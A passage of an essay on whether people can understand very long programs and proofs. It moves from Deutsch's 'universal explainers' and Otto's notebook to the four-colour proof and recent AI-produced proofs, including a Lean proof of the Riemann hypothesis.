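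The step from being able to execute any program to being able to understand it is much weaker. Suppose an alien understands something that no person does, and a woman simulates the alien's brain with pencil and paper. If the simulation understands nothing, her work has produced no understanding. If it does understand, then by Cole's reasoning about the Chinese Room, the understanding belongs to the simulated alien, and the woman has still learned nothing. The ability to run any program is also very common. Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, has it, and nobody thinks the cells can therefore understand everything.

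Deutsch's better answer is that people do not have to simulate the alien because they can learn its explanation. He calls people "universal explainers", who guess at explanations, criticise them and build new concepts out of the ones that survive. He thinks this ability, like computation, has a threshold above which a system can reach every explanation there is. He compares this with place value in arithmetic. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers grow, but ten digits and a rule about position are enough for every whole number.

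This avoids the objection about the woman with the pencil, but computation theory no longer supports the argument. "Universal computer" has an exact definition, and Turing proved that such machines are possible, but nobody has defined a universal explainer as exactly, and Deutsch says that nobody yet knows how human creativity works. His claim that people have passed the crucial point is therefore a conjecture. The comparison with numerals also suggests a limit, because place value lets people write down a number with a trillion digits but does not help them grasp it.

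Deutsch's argument also allows unlimited time, which nobody has. His best answer is that better explanations reduce the time people need. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he argued that everything people understand is becoming easier to understand, because deep theories replace many shallow ones. Someone who knows the laws of motion does not have to memorise tables of planetary positions. When a program has no short explanation, Deutsch can say that no other being could understand it better than people do. An alien with an enormous memory could store a trillion arbitrary entries, but there would be no reason behind them for it to understand.

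That seems right about arbitrary lists, but an explanation could be orderly and still very long. Suppose the shortest account of some program has a million parts, each of which matters to many others. A being that could hold them all in mind might see at once how they fit together. A person could check every link one by one if she lived long enough, but she could never compare more than a few parts directly. Deutsch would have to show that she could always reorganise the account into a few parts, each with a few parts of its own, without hiding connections that matter. Programmers try to do this when they design a system, but do not always succeed.

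### Otto's notebook

People have long used paper to extend their memories. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as other people have beliefs they aren't thinking about. They think the notebook is part of his mind because he always carries it, uses it easily and trusts what it contains.

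If they are right, and Otto's notebook contains the full text of a large program, then the program is in his extended memory. But he is much like the student who memorised five lines without knowing what they were for. If the notebook also contains a correct explanation, Otto has that too, but he still has to connect it with the program before he can use it to correct a misprint or predict the effect of a change.

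Paper can help a person understand a computation as well as store text. A drawing of the pebble squares turns a long series of additions into a shape she can see at a glance, so that she understands the additions herself.

### Thousands of pages and no single reader

Colleagues extend a mind differently, because they can understand things as well as store them. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all the evidence alone. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows something that none of its members knows.

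A larger example is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The proof covers tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no human had fully understood it. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that its AI system had translated the proof into Lean. The company reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, so mathematicians had been right to trust one another's work even though they had missed these errors when reading it.

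It is less clear that the group *understood* the proof. A mathematician can learn that a colleague's theorem is true by taking her word for it, but understanding is harder to pass on. The person with the litmus paper had four facts from four informants and could not see how they fitted together. A team can be in the same position if each member knows only one part of the proof.

Whether a team can do better depends on how the parts connect. Twenty people could each study one of the choices in Dijkstra's lift program and report that it adds the number of floors travelled. Anyone who heard all the reports could work out what the whole program does and why. They would have to trust the reports, but could check any one of them in a minute. In the object-tracking system whose fault lay in the camera control, such summaries would have missed the fault unless someone had thought to mention the light.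 A team can reasonably claim to understand such a system if its members can find a fault like this by talking to each other. If nobody would know whom to ask, it seems more accurate to say that each member understands only a part of the system.

### When a machine writes the summary

A machine could analyze a program too long for any team to study, then report what it found. How much a person learns from the report depends on what it contains and what she can check.

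If she learns from the machine only that a certain program squares its input, and she believes it, she has a true description of what the program does but doesn't know why it does so. Her belief rests on trust, which may be entirely reasonable if the machine has a good record. If the machine also shows her the five lines and the pebble borders, she can check the reason herself and no longer needs to trust the machine. How well she understands the explanation doesn't depend on whether a machine produced it.

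Large programs usually fall in between. She may fully understand the machine's explanation of a program but be unable to confirm it because the program is too long. She then understands a possible mechanism and relies on the machine to be right that the program uses it. Anthropic's diagrams of its language model have a milder version of this problem. Tests like the one that replaced Texas with California give her a reason, independent of the machine, to trust an explanation, but they cover only the cases someone has tried.

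### Who has surveyed the four-colour proof?

Mathematicians have argued about this combination of understanding and trust since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer. According to the theorem, four colours are always enough to colour a map so that countries sharing a border have different colours.

Appel and Haken's strategy is easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries. That map could not contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, merging that country with one of its neighbours would produce a smaller map, which could be coloured with four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, so the country could be restored and given the fourth. Mathematicians call an arrangement reducible if the smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain it. Appel and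 Haken compiled a list of well over a thousand reducible arrangements and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them, so no such map exists.

Most of the arrangements on the list are far more complicated than a country with three neighbours, and the computer took more than a thousand hours to check that all of them are reducible. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this part of the proof is not surveyable, meaning that no mathematician can check it by reading it. He thought mathematicians had always required a proof to be surveyable, so accepting the theorem would mean changing their concept of proof to allow evidence from a computer experiment.

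Tymoczko made the point with a story about Simon, a Martian mathematician so brilliant that his colleagues began to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Readers on Earth would not call that a proof. Tymoczko saw that computers have an advantage over Simon, since engineers can explain why the machines are reliable, but he pointed out that this explanation comes from physics and experience, not mathematics.

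The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people recognise one. If a series of steps leads from the axioms to the theorem, it is a proof whether or not anyone can survey it, and the computer is just a new way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that proofs already relied on experience before computers. For example, a mathematician who adds up a long column of figures by hand relies on her experience that she usually adds correctly.

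Both replies are good answers to the question of whether people can know that the theorem is true, and Georges Gonthier strengthened them in 2005 when he had Coq check the whole proof. But the mathematicians were dissatisfied for another reason. They understood why a list of unavoidable, reducible arrangements would prove the theorem, but the only reason they could give for why such a list exists was that someone had found one. According to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, the mathematician Terence Tao still sees no conceptually clear proof of the theorem, fifty years later.

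### The 722 manuscripts

The four-colour proof was an exception for decades. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems, written largely by an unreleased AI model. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof (Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third). They also found that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

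OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data, not polished articles, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Many readers agreed that they were raw. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish and thought he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her "it would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

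One manuscript claimed to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and the result removed several technical difficulties from the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work. But Kim did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report. He could use the theorem as a programmer uses a routine she knows only by name. If the theorem is true, his conclusions will be true as well, but the proof had not yet passed any independent check.

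This much incomprehension does not show that the proofs are beyond human understanding. In the interviews that HeadTopics summarises, the mathematician Daniel Litt distinguishes proofs that people cannot follow because they are badly explained from proofs too complex to read in a lifetime. At least one of the October manuscripts was badly explained. It took 49 pages to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł announced that he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

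The same article suggests why machine-written proofs are so hard to follow. A mathematician who works on a problem for months tries many approaches that fail, learns from them which steps of the final proof are essential and which are technical details, and writes the proof with this in mind. Tao calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof, and it closely resembles what Naur called the theory of a program. Readers of the October manuscripts mostly lacked it, because OpenAI published a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

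A Lean certificate doesn't close this gap, and it may not even certify the argument that a person reads. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Anders Hansen and his team showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof is probably a correct solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. A person could therefore follow the whole paper and still not understand the proof the computer checked.

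### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a known estimate. The proof was about 17.4 million lines of Lean and came with no readable version. Alpöge first claimed that a readable version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

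The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined long before. Several independent programs then checked the proof, and two of these programs have been proved never to accept a false proof. A sceptic needs to survey very little, as with the proof about five-state machines.

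Hardly anyone understood why the hypothesis was true, and Alpöge did not claim to understand it fully himself. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede drew a conclusion much like Tymoczko's in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argued that mathematicians value proofs because anyone can in principle check one without taking another's word for it, and that this requires a proof people can grasp and share.

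Mathematicians had disagreed about such a case when it was hypothetical. In interviews recorded before the announcement, Jordan Ellenberg said that he would not consider an unreadable Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis to be a proof *for him*. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thought such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could divide it and study one piece at a time.

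De Moura's prediction held up well. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a Lean proof that was 99.6 per cent shorter. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes this and several attempts to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) adds the shortest such attempt, which Olga Holtz published on 2 December.

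| Version | Length |
|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 17.4 million lines |
| Sernau's compact Lean proof | 76,000 lines |
| Sernau's more readable Lean proof | about 300,000 lines |
| Two detailed explanations in prose | 1,687 and 1,155 pages |
| Michael Rubinstein's account of the basic argument | 15 steps |
| Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* | 6 pages |

The experts studied their Pascal program at nine lines a minute. At that speed, the original would take 16 years of full-time work to read, and the compact version would take three and a half weeks. Both figures are too low, since Lean proofs are much harder to read than a program about student records. The more readable of Sernau's versions is about four times as long as the compact one. A reader may need the steps that a very short text leaves out, although Wilkenfeld's account links understanding with short representations.

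Rubinstein explains that one of the central ideas is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible yet limited in size, two requirements that are in tension. A simple case shows how this can prove something. A whole number divisible by 1,000 is either 0 or at least 1,000 away from 0, so if a mathematician can show that it is less than 1,000 away, it must be 0. Someone who knows this idea has a sense of why the proof might work, although she is still far from being able to rebuild it.

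The longer explanations relied heavily on AI, and at the end of November no independent mathematician had reviewed them in full. A reader at that time could follow the main argument and trust Lean that the hypothesis is true. To be sure that a particular step in the prose matched the checked proof, she had to compare the two herself or trust whoever had written the prose.

The speed of this progress supports Deutsch's optimism, because a text far too long to read turned out to have a much shorter replacement. Alpöge had guessed that most of his lines were unnecessary. But mathematicians who want to know why a theorem is true can replace a bad proof with any better proof of it, while engineers who want to know why a particular language model gives a dangerous answer have to explain that model. A shorter program that behaves slightly differently may leave out the part that produces the answer,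 and nobody knows whether an exact replacement short enough to read exists.
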